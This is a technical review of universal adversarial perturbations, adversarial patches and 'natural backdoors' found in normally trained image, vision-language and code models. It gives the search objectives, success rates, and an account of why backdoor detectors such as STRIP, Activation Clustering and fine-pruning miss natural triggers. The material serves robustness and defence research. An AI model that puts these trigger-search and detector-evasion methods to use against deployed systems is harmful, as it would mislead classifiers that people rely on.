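Projection depends on how we measure the perturbation's size. If the limit applies to each of its values, any value above ε becomes ε and any value below −ε becomes −ε. If the limit applies to straight-line length, a perturbation that is too long is scaled down to the limit, so a δ of length 9 under a limit of 6 is multiplied by two thirds. Park and colleagues limited the length to 6, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, this changes each value by about 4 steps on the 256-level scale.

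For a single image, the gradient in the second step works out as

Σ p(k) × [gradient of logit(k) − gradient of logit(t)], summed over all classes k other than t

where p(k) is the probability of class k. A step against it raises the target logit relative to the others, and the strongest competitors count most. When an image has almost all its probability on t, every other p(k) is close to zero and the image hardly affects the average. The images that have not yet moved therefore steer the later steps.

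Averaging the gradients over many images shrinks the parts that help only on particular images. Suppose each image's gradient is the sum of a part common to all images, with length 1, and an individual part, with length 5, and that the individual parts point in unrelated directions. For one image, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the common part is 0.20. Over 100 images, the common part keeps its length of 1, but the individual parts partly cancel and their average has a length of about 0.5, so the cosine rises to 0.89. After many steps, δ consists mainly of changes that raise the target logit on almost any image.

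### The image as noise

One usually thinks of a perturbation as noise on top of an image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, argue that for universal perturbations the roles are reversed. They give the network three inputs: the image a, the perturbation b by itself, and their sum c. Each produces a list of 1,000 logits, and they compare the lists using the Pearson correlation,

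r = covariance of the two lists / (standard deviation of the first × standard deviation of the second)

which is 1 if the logits rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if there is no linear relation. If the logits of c correlate more strongly with those of b than with those of a, then b contributes more to the result.

They first tested the method on VGG-19 by adding the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, the network gave the sum a third class, and the averages were closer, at 0.63 and 0.33. The method is therefore reliable when one photograph clearly determines the sum's class.

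For a perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the logits of the sum followed those of the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph. With moderate random noise added to the same photograph instead, the photograph's logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the sum. The photograph therefore acted much like noise added to the perturbation. A universal perturbation without a target class dominated less clearly. By contrast, when a perturbation was made for a single image, the logits of the sum still correlated better with those of the image, even though the network misclassified the sum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation has little meaning by itself and forms the target's features only in combination with its own image.

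These comparisons centre on one randomly chosen photograph, whereas *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000. The paper searched for a perturbation that makes the network's output on an image plus the perturbation match its output on the perturbation alone. Some agreement therefore follows from the objective, but it was not obvious that so small a change could achieve it. Four networks assigned the perturbation alone to a class with 94% to 100% confidence, and they assigned between 78% and 93% of test images to that class when the perturbation was added. In VGG-19, the activations for the perturbed image gradually became less similar to those for the original image and more similar to those for the perturbation, and the change was complete by the last convolutional layer.

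If images only act as noise, the attacker's choice of images for the search should not matter much. Zhang and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations on ImageNet's training images and on three unrelated collections, two of everyday objects and one of scenes. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations moved an average of 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet test images into the target class for each set, so an attacker does not need the training data. White images and pure random noise worked less well as backgrounds, which suggests that the search depends on the kind of interference that natural images provide.

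Zhang and colleagues also say that the perturbation makes the image's features unrecognisable to the network, but a low correlation does not establish this. Suppose the network added the image's logits to the perturbation's, and the perturbation's varied five times as widely. The sum would have a correlation of 0.98 with the perturbation and only 0.20 with the image, but it would still contain every difference between one image and another. The correlation measures which input contributes more, and the smaller contribution may still be usable.

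### Patterns that look like their class

Averaging over images also changes what the perturbation looks like. Park and colleagues worked mainly with a ResNet-18 and 60 ImageNet classes merged into ten broad ones, such as "bird", "feline" and "truck". When they magnified the perturbations, they saw nothing recognisable in those made for single images, but the universal ones contained shapes like dog and cat heads, birds and car outlines.

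A person may notice a bird's head in a perturbation that is irrelevant to the network, so the researchers tested which parts of the perturbations mattered. They cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from each perturbation, scaled them to equal strength, and measured the attack success rate of each square alone. The squares with the highest rates were those that looked most like the target class.

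Universal perturbations are also less sensitive to being moved than perturbations made for single images. Park and colleagues shifted both kinds across 256 test images, wrapping them around at the edges. The single-image perturbations fell to the chance rate of 10% after shifts of more than eight pixels, while the universal ones kept part of their effect. We would expect this because a universal perturbation δ has to work on a photograph and also on a copy of it shifted to the left, since both are ordinary pictures. Shifting that copy and δ together back to the right returns the photograph to its original place and leaves δ to the right of where it began. If the network's answer does not depend on where things are in the frame, the shifted δ must work on the original photograph too.

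### Strong response, weak evidence

In Park and colleagues' relabelling test, another network learned little from universal perturbations, even though such a pattern can resemble an object like a bird. Accuracy was only 23.2%, against 74.5% for perturbations made for single images. Guessing gives 10%, and a classifier fitted to the features of an untrained ResNet-18 reaches more than 30%.

The loss sets in as soon as images begin to share perturbations:

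| Images sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Recognisable shapes become obvious only when about 64 or more images share a perturbation, by which point most of the useful information has gone. Dividing the permitted change between two images does not fully explain the loss, since perturbations for single images at half the size still gave 76.6% accuracy, far above the 57.1% for pairs at full size. The variety of the images is not the main problem either, since computing each perturbation on images from only one of the ten classes raised the accuracy from 23.2% to just 23.9%.

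The remaining information is still mostly non-robust. In a variant that limited the change per pixel value, universal perturbations gave 26.5% accuracy with random target labels. When Park and colleagues instead assigned each class a fixed wrong label, so that traces of robust features pointed away from the right answer, accuracy was 19.1%, still well above chance. As they amplified a universal perturbation computed on a normally trained network, that network responded more and more strongly, but an adversarially trained one did not respond at any strength, despite the perturbation's bird-like shapes.

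A pattern can dominate a network's output even if it carries little information about the class. Suppose photographs of birds score 0.2 on average along some direction and other photographs score 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Someone who knew only this score would classify just 54% of an even mix correctly, because the score barely differs between the classes in natural photographs. But a perturbation made of many small aligned pixel changes might add 10 to the score, which is 50 times the average difference between birds and everything else. If the network gives the direction a weight of 1, the bird logit rises by 10, which is more than the leading class's lead over it on most pictures.

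This may also explain why the new network learns so little. If nearly the same strong pattern accompanies every "bird" label, the network can fit its training set by detecting that pattern, without learning the many weaker cues that distinguish real birds. Perturbations made for single images can contain different cues in different pictures, exposing the network to more of them. Park and colleagues found that separately computed universal perturbations for one class look very similar, and that using more of them in the training set improved accuracy only marginally.

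The targeted effect of a perturbation is largely specific to the network it was made for. Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" perturbation for each of five networks and applied it to the other four. It still changed the predictions for 35% to 83% of images, but outside the closely related pair VGG-16 and VGG-19, it moved fewer than 2% into the "sea lion" class in every case.

### Different images, different targets

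Newer attacks on larger models test how widely the dominant-feature account applies. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a single perturbation that sends different images to different targets, which would be impossible if the perturbation reduced the image to noise. The paper attacks LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, models with seven or eight billion parameters that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. The perturbation was a visible border six pixels wide, identical on every image. Each category of image had its own target answer, and an attack counted as successful only if the model produced exactly the assigned words.

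On Qwen2.5-VL, a border with two targets succeeded on 93% of unseen pictures, one with five targets on 66%, and one with nine on 31%. The test sets were small, so these rates are rough. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited number of pixels for encoding the different outcomes. With eight targets, four corner patches totaling 1,600 pixels, compared with the border's 7,056, failed completely on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

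To explain how this works, they approximate the features of a perturbed picture by

features(x + δ) ≈ features(δ) + J x

where J is the table of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, taken at δ. The first term is the same for every picture and moves all of them to a distant region of the feature space. The second depends on the picture and deflects it towards one target or another. Measurements on LLaVA-1.5 fit this description. The features of the border on a black background lay in the middle of those of all the perturbed pictures, and around that point the pictures formed separate clusters according to their original content. The formula itself is only a qualitative guide, because its error reached 85% or more on two of the models for inputs of realistic size.

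The first term corresponds to the dominance that Zhang and colleagues measured. The second shows that enough information about the image survives to determine the answer, at least when the attacker optimises the perturbation to use it. "Noise" therefore fairly describes the image's contribution to the result, but the network still retains information about the image.

### Pushing away from a class

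The other assumption to test is that a universal attack has to supply a strong feature of some other class. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed a patch for infrared pictures of people without choosing any class to imitate. They collected the features that a model produces for ordinary pictures of people, computed their mean μ, and found the main directions U in which they vary, for example with pose or distance. For a picture with the patch and features z′, they then maximised

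‖(I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ)‖²

which is the squared length of the part of z′ − μ that lies outside those directions. A large value means that the features have changed in a way that people in ordinary pictures do not. Two further terms disturb the similarities between pictures and regulate the patch's appearance.

The models were four versions of CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of written class names. Hu and colleagues adapted them to infrared images and gave them 80 classes to choose from. The same patch design, optimised separately for each model, made OpenAI's CLIP choose a class other than "person" for 94.33% of 300 pictures, but made Meta-CLIP do so for only 34.33%. Without the term described above, the rate on OpenAI's model fell to 35.00%.

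The published examples for that model include "zebra", "giraffe", "elephant" and "frisbee", all produced by one patch. A strong giraffe feature would be expected to produce "giraffe" nearly every time, so the patch seems to weaken the match with "person" and let the rest of the picture influence which class wins. However, a few examples cannot show how evenly the labels are spread, and the winning class also gained in score. The size of that gain is uncertain because two tables give average rises of 30.80 and 98.75 for what appears to be the same experiment. Some gain is also expected because the researchers identify the winning class afterwards as the one with the highest score.

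A patch of this kind does not meet the definition of a trigger, because it has no target class and works on pictures of one category. But it shows that an attack can be universal within a category without producing a dominant label. The objective alone does not determine whether a dominant label appears. Ye and colleagues also only pushed features away from their original direction, yet VGG-19 assigned 93% of images to one class. Their perturbation could alter every pixel and had to work on 1,000 classes, whereas Hu and colleagues restricted theirs to a small grid of curved lines on images of people. Either difference might explain the wider spread of labels in Hu and colleagues' results, and neither experiment separates the two.

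## Triggers found in normally trained models

Universal perturbations change every pixel slightly, so an attacker usually has to edit the image file. A visible patch can have the same effect when placed in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table. VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained normally on ImageNet, classified the picture as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, the network classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

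To compute a patch p for a target class t, they solve

maximise over p: average over images x, places l and transformations r of log P(t | x with p pasted at l after r)

where P is the probability the network gives to the class, and r rotates and rescales the patch. Maximising the logarithm of this probability is the same as minimising the cross-entropy towards t, so this is the search for a targeted universal perturbation with two more things to average over. Averaging over images makes the patch work on any background. Averaging over places and rotations means that whoever puts down the sticker doesn't have to position it exactly.

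Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet networks. For each patch size, they pasted each patch at random places on 400 test images. They computed some patches using all five networks together and others using four, keeping the fifth for testing. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less well than any of the computed patches, so the networks treated the patches as stronger evidence for the "toaster" class than the picture.

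Brown and colleagues believe this happens because each photograph in image classification has only one correct label, even when it shows several things. The network therefore has to learn which item is most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a model that labels each object separately should call the patch a toaster and still recognise the banana. The patch was less effective on a phone app whose model they had not used in the search, and it had to fill a significant part of the picture to work there.

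### Searching for a small trigger

Brown and colleagues chose the size of the patch themselves. Tao and colleagues made it part of the search, using the formula for stamping a pattern δ on an image through a mask m:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Both m and δ are now unknown, and the search solves

minimise over m and δ: average over x of loss(x′, t) + λ × k × (size of m / β)^b

The first term is the cross-entropy towards the target class. The second is a penalty on the mask, in which β is the size limit, λ and k are weights, and b is a power greater than 1. With b = 4 and k = 1, for example, the penalty before weighting by λ is 0.06 for a mask at half the limit, 1 at the limit and 5.1 at one and a half times the limit. The search can therefore add pixels with little penalty until the mask nears the limit, after which each further pixel increases the penalty much more.

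A search for triggers will find stickers if it limits the number of changed pixels, and faint overlays if it limits the largest mask value. On a 224 by 224 image, a solid sticker of 22 by 22 pixels changes only 484 pixels, but its largest mask value is 1. An overlay with a mask of 0.2 everywhere changes all 50,176 pixels, but its largest mask value is only 0.2.

For colour filters and warped images, Tao and colleagues instead use an encoder network to turn the image into features, a single small layer to alter them, and a decoder to turn them back into an image. The search adjusts only the small layer. It limits how far the altered image can be from the original, measured as either the straight-line distance between their pixels or the distance between their features.

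### Four conditions for a backdoor

Tao and colleagues set four conditions for both injected and natural backdoors, and these conditions match the definition of a trigger. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs (*functionality*) and assign inputs with the trigger to the target class (*exploitability*). The same transformation must work on most inputs (*trigger uniformity*) without changing how a person classifies them (*human perception stability*).

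One formula covers both exploitability and uniformity by requiring the average loss towards the target class to stay below a small threshold once the trigger is in place. The size limit β stands in for human perception. Tao and colleagues took this limit from published attacks, accepting a natural trigger if it was no larger than an injected trigger of the same kind. This allows a fair comparison between the two, but doesn't show that people would give the same answers with the trigger present. For instance, a pixel count is the same whether the new pixels show random colours or a recognisable object.

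Uniformity is also a loose condition for some triggers. It is meant to exclude adversarial examples, which need a new calculation for every input. But two of the trigger types in the study use a network to compute a different pattern for each image, and they count as uniform because that network is fixed. By the same reasoning, a fixed program that computes an ordinary adversarial example for any image would also count as uniform. The condition is much stricter for a sticker that has the same pixels every time.

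### What the search found

Tao and colleagues searched 56 downloaded models for natural backdoors: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse programs. Half of the image classifiers used ImageNet and half CIFAR-10. They found 315 backdoors, while three earlier trigger-inversion tools found 24, 53 and 65 in the same models. Much of the difference comes from searching for more kinds of trigger, because the earlier tools found only patches.

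The smallest example is a patch for VGG-16 that covers 0.9% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels. It changed the model's prediction to the target class for 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A trigger that earlier researchers had planted in an ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image, about five times the area.

The next table gives the success rates on the 20 CIFAR-10 models for triggers meant to work on images of every class.

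| Kind of trigger | What it does to the image | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Replaces a small region with a fixed pattern | 88.31% | 75.89% | 95.54% |
| Dynamic | Adds a small pattern that varies in content and place | 83.58% | 59.10% | 97.96% |
| Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, with a shape and place that vary | 57.73% | 37.46% | 82.08% |
| Composite | Replaces half of the image | 99.95% | 99.86% | 100.00% |
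| Image warping | Bends lines slightly | 31.50% | 18.90% | 46.38% |
| Invisible | Adds a faint change to the whole image | 95.53% | 73.45% | 99.60% |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint pattern | 86.39% | 61.34% | 99.91% |
| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 60.47% | 91.89% |
| Stripes | Adds a regular wave pattern | 68.65% | 39.32% | 86.31% |
| Colour filter | Changes the colours throughout | 67.99% | 29.51% | 94.41% |
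| Style change | Gives the image a look such as sunrise light | 89.78% | 74.12% | 98.08% |

For each model and kind of trigger, the search tried five or six random target classes, and the table uses the highest rate. The averages therefore describe each model's most vulnerable class among those tried, and an attacker who needs a particular class may do worse. The rates also include images that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. If all those images are still classified correctly, the 88.31% for patches means that 87.0% of the other images were classified as the target class, and the 31.50% for warping means that only 23.9% were.

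Tao and colleagues conclude that natural warping backdoors do not exist in practice, because the small twists this trigger uses do not occur in real pictures. If they are right, a normally trained network is sensitive only to changes that resemble some variation in its training data. However, failing to find such a backdoor does not prove that none exists, since the search could also fail because its single small layer cannot express the right warp.

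Another kind of trigger had no counterpart among the injected attacks studied. It changes an image's spatial frequencies, mostly those for fine detail, and leaves a pattern like raindrops or ripples. It averaged 89.40% on the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

### When the trigger covers half the picture

The composite trigger has the highest rate in the table but is the weakest evidence of a flaw. It replaces half of every image. In the published example, the left half of the trigger resembles part of an aeroplane. Someone shown half a car beside half an aeroplane might answer "car", "aeroplane" or "both", so a classifier that must pick one class is not clearly wrong to pick either. Tao and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because half an image from another class is very likely to change the prediction.

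The size limit could not exclude this case, because the limit came from an injected attack that also replaced half the image. In that attack, however, the two halves led to a third class. For example, a model might label an aeroplane beside a car as "cat", which no person would do. Whether a natural composite trigger causes an equally clear error depends on what its half shows and on the target class. Settling this would require asking people to label the altered images, which the study did not do. The 0.9% patch raises no such doubt, since it leaves more than 99% of the image unchanged.

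### Where the triggers come from

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the data set. They computed triggers jointly on three CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures (VGG-13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet) and tested them on five others. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of the images. The least transferable trigger, a change of features meant for every class, worked on about half the images on three of the five networks, compared with 10% for guessing.

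*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, adds an experiment with three networks, each trained on a random 80% of the data. The triggers computed on these networks all consisted mainly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two networks 80.9% to 96.3% of the time.

These results show that models trained on similar data share triggers. They don't establish that the data is the cause, because the models were also trained on the same task, and any two random 80% samples share most of their images. A stronger test would be to change the data and check whether the triggers change too, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did when they swapped spatial frequencies.

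How well a trigger works on other networks also depends on architecture. Triggers computed on ResNets worked less well on the two smallest VGG networks, and most of those computed on VGG networks did much worse outside that family. The 2024 version also compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. Triggers from the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, but one trigger from the transformer succeeded on 80.40% of images there and 72.40% on the ResNet-50. Tao and colleagues report that the transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. This suggests that some triggers exploit regularities in the data that many networks learn, and others exploit details of one kind of network. The comparison is narrow, however, because the 80.40% trigger only had to turn class 5 into class 3. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, these are dogs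 and cats, which already look alike.

Training settings had less effect. Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 while changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. Smaller batches, with fewer images per training step, lowered the success rates by about 20%, but the old triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more.

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause more directly in models that process program code. In a model that finds code to match a written query, they searched for a trigger that would make a piece of code rank higher for queries containing "file". They found a variable name with five parts, one of which was "filename". In the training data, the association between "filename" and "file" was 6.5 standard deviations above the average for all words. Code with the whole trigger appeared on average 31% of the way down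 the results. Without "filename" it fell to 41%, while removing any other part generally made little difference.

This links the trigger to a measurable regularity in the data, but the regularity does not explain the whole effect. A trigger made of the five most strongly associated words did only slightly better than five random words. The search found a combination of words that the model responds to and that word counts alone would not have revealed.

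### Why detectors for planted triggers miss them

Several defences look for the ways in which a planted trigger differs from ordinary features, and a natural trigger gives them little to find. STRIP, for example, blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and measures how much the predictions vary. Its measure is the entropy,

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), summed over all classes k

where p(k) is the probability of class k. If a ten-class model gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly, H is 0.11 bits. If it is torn equally between two classes, H is 1 bit. A planted trigger usually keeps forcing its target class whatever the blend contains, so unusually low entropy gives it away.

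Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on 20 ImageNet models, setting it to reject 1% of clean images. For triggers that change a few pixels of images of any class, it missed fewer than 20% of trigger images on only three models (four in the 2024 version of the paper). For triggers that target a single class, it did so on only one. It failed on every model against triggers that change the style or colours. Tao and colleagues explain that a natural trigger uses features the model has learned from ordinary images. When STRIP blends a trigger image with a clean one, the features of the clean image compete with those of the trigger, so the prediction varies much as it would for two clean images.

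Other defences fail for similar reasons. Activation Clustering divides the images assigned to a class into two groups by their last-layer features, and treats a clear gap between the groups as a sign of poisoning. Images with natural triggers mix with the clean ones, so no clear gap appears. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images seldom activate, assuming that a planted trigger uses them. It hardly changed the success of natural patches, which apparently work through neurons the model needs.

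Chen and colleagues compared planted and natural triggers inside CodeBERT, a small language model for code. In the last of its 12 layers, a planted trigger moved the features of an input by an average distance of 7.82, and a natural one by 2.82. The planted triggers they tested also worked almost every time on the task of spotting faulty code, while the natural ones were weaker. This stronger effect is part of why planted triggers are easier to notice.

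### Retraining against the triggers

If natural triggers use ordinary features, removing them requires changing what the model learns. Tao and colleagues tried model hardening, a form of adversarial training that uses triggers instead of small perturbations. They repeatedly searched for a trigger that worked on the current model, then retrained the model to resist it. They hardened one copy of a CIFAR-10 model against patches and another against changes to features, then searched both for new triggers.

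| Measure | Original model | Hardened against patches | Hardened against feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Success of patch triggers | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Success of dynamic triggers | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Success of input-aware triggers | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Success of composite triggers | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
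| Success of colour filters | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Success of style changes | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Hardening against patches greatly reduced the success of patches and dynamic triggers and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but style changes still worked on 73% of images. After hardening against feature changes, patches still succeeded 82% of the time. A defender would apparently have to train against each family of triggers, including any not yet discovered.

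Hardening did not help at all against composite triggers. Tao and colleagues suggest that hardening removes low-level features the model has overfitted, and that a composite trigger may not depend on such features. This fits the doubt about whether a person would still see the original class in such an image. If half the image shows the target class, training that preserves accuracy should not stop the model from responding to it.

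Ordinary adversarial training gave mixed results on five ImageNet ResNet-50s, each trained to resist perturbations of a different size. Patch triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time on the models trained against small perturbations. Attacking the model trained against the largest perturbations required a patch bigger than the size limit, but that model's accuracy on clean images was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. Feature changes succeeded 20% of the time on a model trained with a perturbation limit of 1 and 60% of the time on one trained with a limit of 3, so training against larger perturbations did not always make a model more resistant to triggers.

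### Larger models and other tasks

Natural triggers also exist outside image classification. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues studied normally trained models that analyse compiled programs. A trigger for these models can be as small as one added instruction.

The success rate of such triggers varies widely. When Chen and colleagues tried to make models misjudge whether code was faulty, the triggers succeeded on 62% and 74% of inputs for UniXcoder, depending on the direction of the change, but on 3% and 10% for CodeT5. In a harder task, the trigger had to make the model replace a word such as "open" with its opposite in a written summary. The average success rate was 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder, each with about a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues describe natural backdoors as prevalent in these models too. A pattern that works on 5–7% of inputs is a weakness,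 but it fails the uniformity condition because it does not send most inputs to the target.

One attack targeted GPT-3.5 without access to its weights, by training a surrogate with 350 million parameters on its answers. Of the three triggers transferred from the surrogate to GPT-3.5, one worked on 12% of inputs and the other two failed. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this result gives little indication of how current models would respond.

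### Using a classifier for another task

An attacker can also exploit a model's existing tendencies without choosing a single target class. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, look for one fixed mask that makes an unmodified classifier sort inputs by a property it was not meant to report. The mask changes the brightness, colour or geometry of different regions of the image. The attacker applies it to every input and reads the model's usual outputs as labels for that property.

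The first target was a classifier of handwritten digits. A mask found by search made it answer "4" for the letter A and "8" for the letter B on 96% of 2,000 new letters. The second target was Falconsai, a vision transformer that labels images as "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). With a mask over photographs of faces, its two labels separated people listed in the data set as black or white with 73% to 86% accuracy in three runs. Accuracy was 64% or 65% for age above or below 25 and between 64% and 66% for gender, where guessing would give 50%.

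Such a mask has to preserve a difference between inputs and move the decision boundary so that the model's answer depends on that difference. It therefore does not meet the definition of a trigger. A perfect trigger for "nsfw" would make the model give every face that label, which would be useless for sorting, with an accuracy of 50%. In this respect the mask resembles the border in *Semantic Router*, which led the model to give different answers for different pictures.

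Cerreta and Costa say that the mask activates a bias already in the model. In 12 runs on the ethnicity task, the search always paired "white" with "nsfw", which suggests a consistent tendency, but they do not conclude that the training data were biased. The digit experiment suggests a broader explanation. A digit classifier has no obvious bias about the letters A and B, but it responds to loops and straight strokes, and a mask can turn that general sensitivity into a letter detector. Likewise, a mask that changes brightness and colour could make the second model respond to skin tone even if its original decisions depended on it very little. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how well the model's scores predict ethnicity without a mask, which the results do not show.

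The practical threat is also limited. A search on Falconsai's model could take up to 26 million queries, while NIST gives a figure of fewer than 1,000 for recent query-based adversarial examples. The search also used thousands of labelled faces, which an attacker could use to train a separate classifier directly. Cerreta and Costa describe the attack as fully black-box, but they guide the search with a map of influential pixels made by a method that normally requires the model's gradients. An attacker who can only submit images would have to get that map another way, perhaps from a surrogate model, or search without it.

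## Pasted objects and written labels as triggers

An optimiser produced most of the triggers described so far, and nobody could have predicted what they would look like. A person can also choose an ordinary object as a trigger. If someone correctly predicts that pasting a photograph of a certain object into an image will change a classifier's answer, they probably understand which features the classifier associates with the class.

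### Predicting an object that changes the answer

A copy-and-paste attack inserts one natural image into another so that a classifier gives an unexpected answer. *Activation Atlas* (Carter et al., 2019) includes three early examples. According to *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021), Carter's group collected visual features that a network responds to, compared those it assigned to two different classes, and used the differences to come up with objects to paste.

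Casper and colleagues looked for features that turn one particular class into another. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a source class, such as "bee", and a target class, such as "fly".
2. Compute patches that move pictures of bees to "fly". Instead of adjusting pixels, adjust the internal activations of an image generator, so that the patches contain shapes a person can describe.
3. Look through the patches for anything that resembles a real object.
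4. Paste photographs of that object into pictures of bees and run the classifier.

Patches computed to make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. In the published example, the network classified a photograph as "bee" with 55% confidence, and as "fly" with 97% confidence with a traffic light pasted in. This tests whether the circles cause the change. A computed patch may instead work through a fine texture that nobody notices, which a photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to share.

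The features that are useful for an attack depend on the source class. Patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies, presumably because an image of a bee already contains some of the evidence for "fly". Similarly, pasting in a blue object made the network label Indian elephants as African ones. But when the researchers generated images of what the network responds to for each kind of elephant, the images for African elephants had no more blue than those for Indian elephants.

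These examples show that such objects exist, but not how common they are. For most attacks the researchers tried up to ten photographs, and they published the six of 50 source pictures on which the target's probability rose most. Pasting in an object often has very little effect. Adding small pictures of the target class itself to random images gave that class an average probability of 0.24%, compared with 0.1% for an even split over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The tennis ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' example is therefore an unusually strong feature.

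### How often pasted objects work

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the human guess with a search through 265,457 natural images. For each pair of classes, they computed ten patches with the generator. They ran these patches and all the natural images through an ImageNet ResNet-18 and compared their features in the last hidden layer. They discarded natural images for which the network ranked the target class in its top ten predictions, then took the 300 remaining images most similar to a computed patch. They pasted each of these into 50 photographs of the source class and kept the ten that raised the target class's probability most.

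The search found working objects for all nine ImageNet attacks that earlier papers had reported. Casper and colleagues then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network easily confuses. Of the 50,000 images it selected, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, not counting pictures that the network already assigned to the target class. As a control, they screened pieces cut from photographs of the target class equally strictly, and 10.4% reached that rate. An object found by the search was about two thirds as likely to reach it as a piece of the target class. Both percentages are probably somewhat high, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and the researchers apparently used the same ones to choose the objects and to measure their success.

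Pasted images of cats made the network label photocopiers as printers and envelopes as cartons, and images of young children made it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute the carton and tricycle errors to biases in the data, and others, such as red cars that produce "fiddler crab", to the way the network represents images. They give no counts from the training photographs to support this division. The filter also let through some unsurprising objects, such as African elephants, which made the network label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant.

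The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to get pictures of ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related classes, because a vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for something else is dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural images worked on at least half the source pictures, although the computed patches usually did. 54% of the natural images worked on at least one picture. Most pasted objects are therefore weak triggers, or do not meet the definition, because they change the classification of few pictures or only of pictures from a similar class.

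### Whether people can find a trigger

Testing whether a tool helps people understand a network requires a case with a known answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created 12 such cases by planting triggers in a ResNet-50, each meant to make it predict a particular class. Four were patches, such as a smiley face for "bullfrog", and four were styles, such as the look of wood grain. The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork for "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of images and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the natural objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

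People then tried to identify the triggers from images generated by different tools. Of seven existing methods, the feature-level patches from the 2021 study helped most on average. The automated search did comparably well, according to the 2022 paper by Casper and colleagues, and combinations of tools helped more than any single one. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues tried 16 tools that highlight the influential parts of a given picture. These did worse, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even on pictures that contained the trigger.

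These tests may overstate how well people would find natural weaknesses, because planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations. The fork is the trigger closest to a natural weakness, since even a network trained normally on ImageNet learns to associate forks with classes of food.

### Objects that accompany a class

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, find accompanying objects by taking parts of a picture away. The vision transformers they use can process a picture with any one of its 196 tiles, or patches, missing, so nothing has to cover the gap. The influence of patch k is the drop in the correct class's probability when it is missing:

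influence(k) = p(full picture) − p(picture without patch k)

They then compare the patches inside and outside the box that human annotators drew around the object:

ratio = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside it

Suppose a network gives "ping-pong ball" a probability of 90%. If removing the ball lowers this to 85% and removing part of the player's arm lowers it to 70%, the influences are 0.05 and 0.20, and the ratio is 4.

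Kang and colleagues compared three transformers with the same architecture on 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for the model trained with labels in the ordinary way and 0.68 for a model first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. It was 0.35 for DINO, which also starts with unlabelled pictures but learns from them differently. In the model trained with labels, the highest class averages were 4.99 for "space bar", 3.84 for "puck" and 3.35 for "ping-pong ball". In sports pictures the models often responded to the person instead of the equipment, and in some other pictures they responded to a watermark.

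A high ratio does not always indicate a fault. The keyboard around a space bar is good evidence that the space bar is there. The annotators also drew boxes inconsistently, enclosing a few plants in one picture of rapeseed and the whole field in another. The method can also miss large objects, since removing one patch of a person leaves the rest in view.

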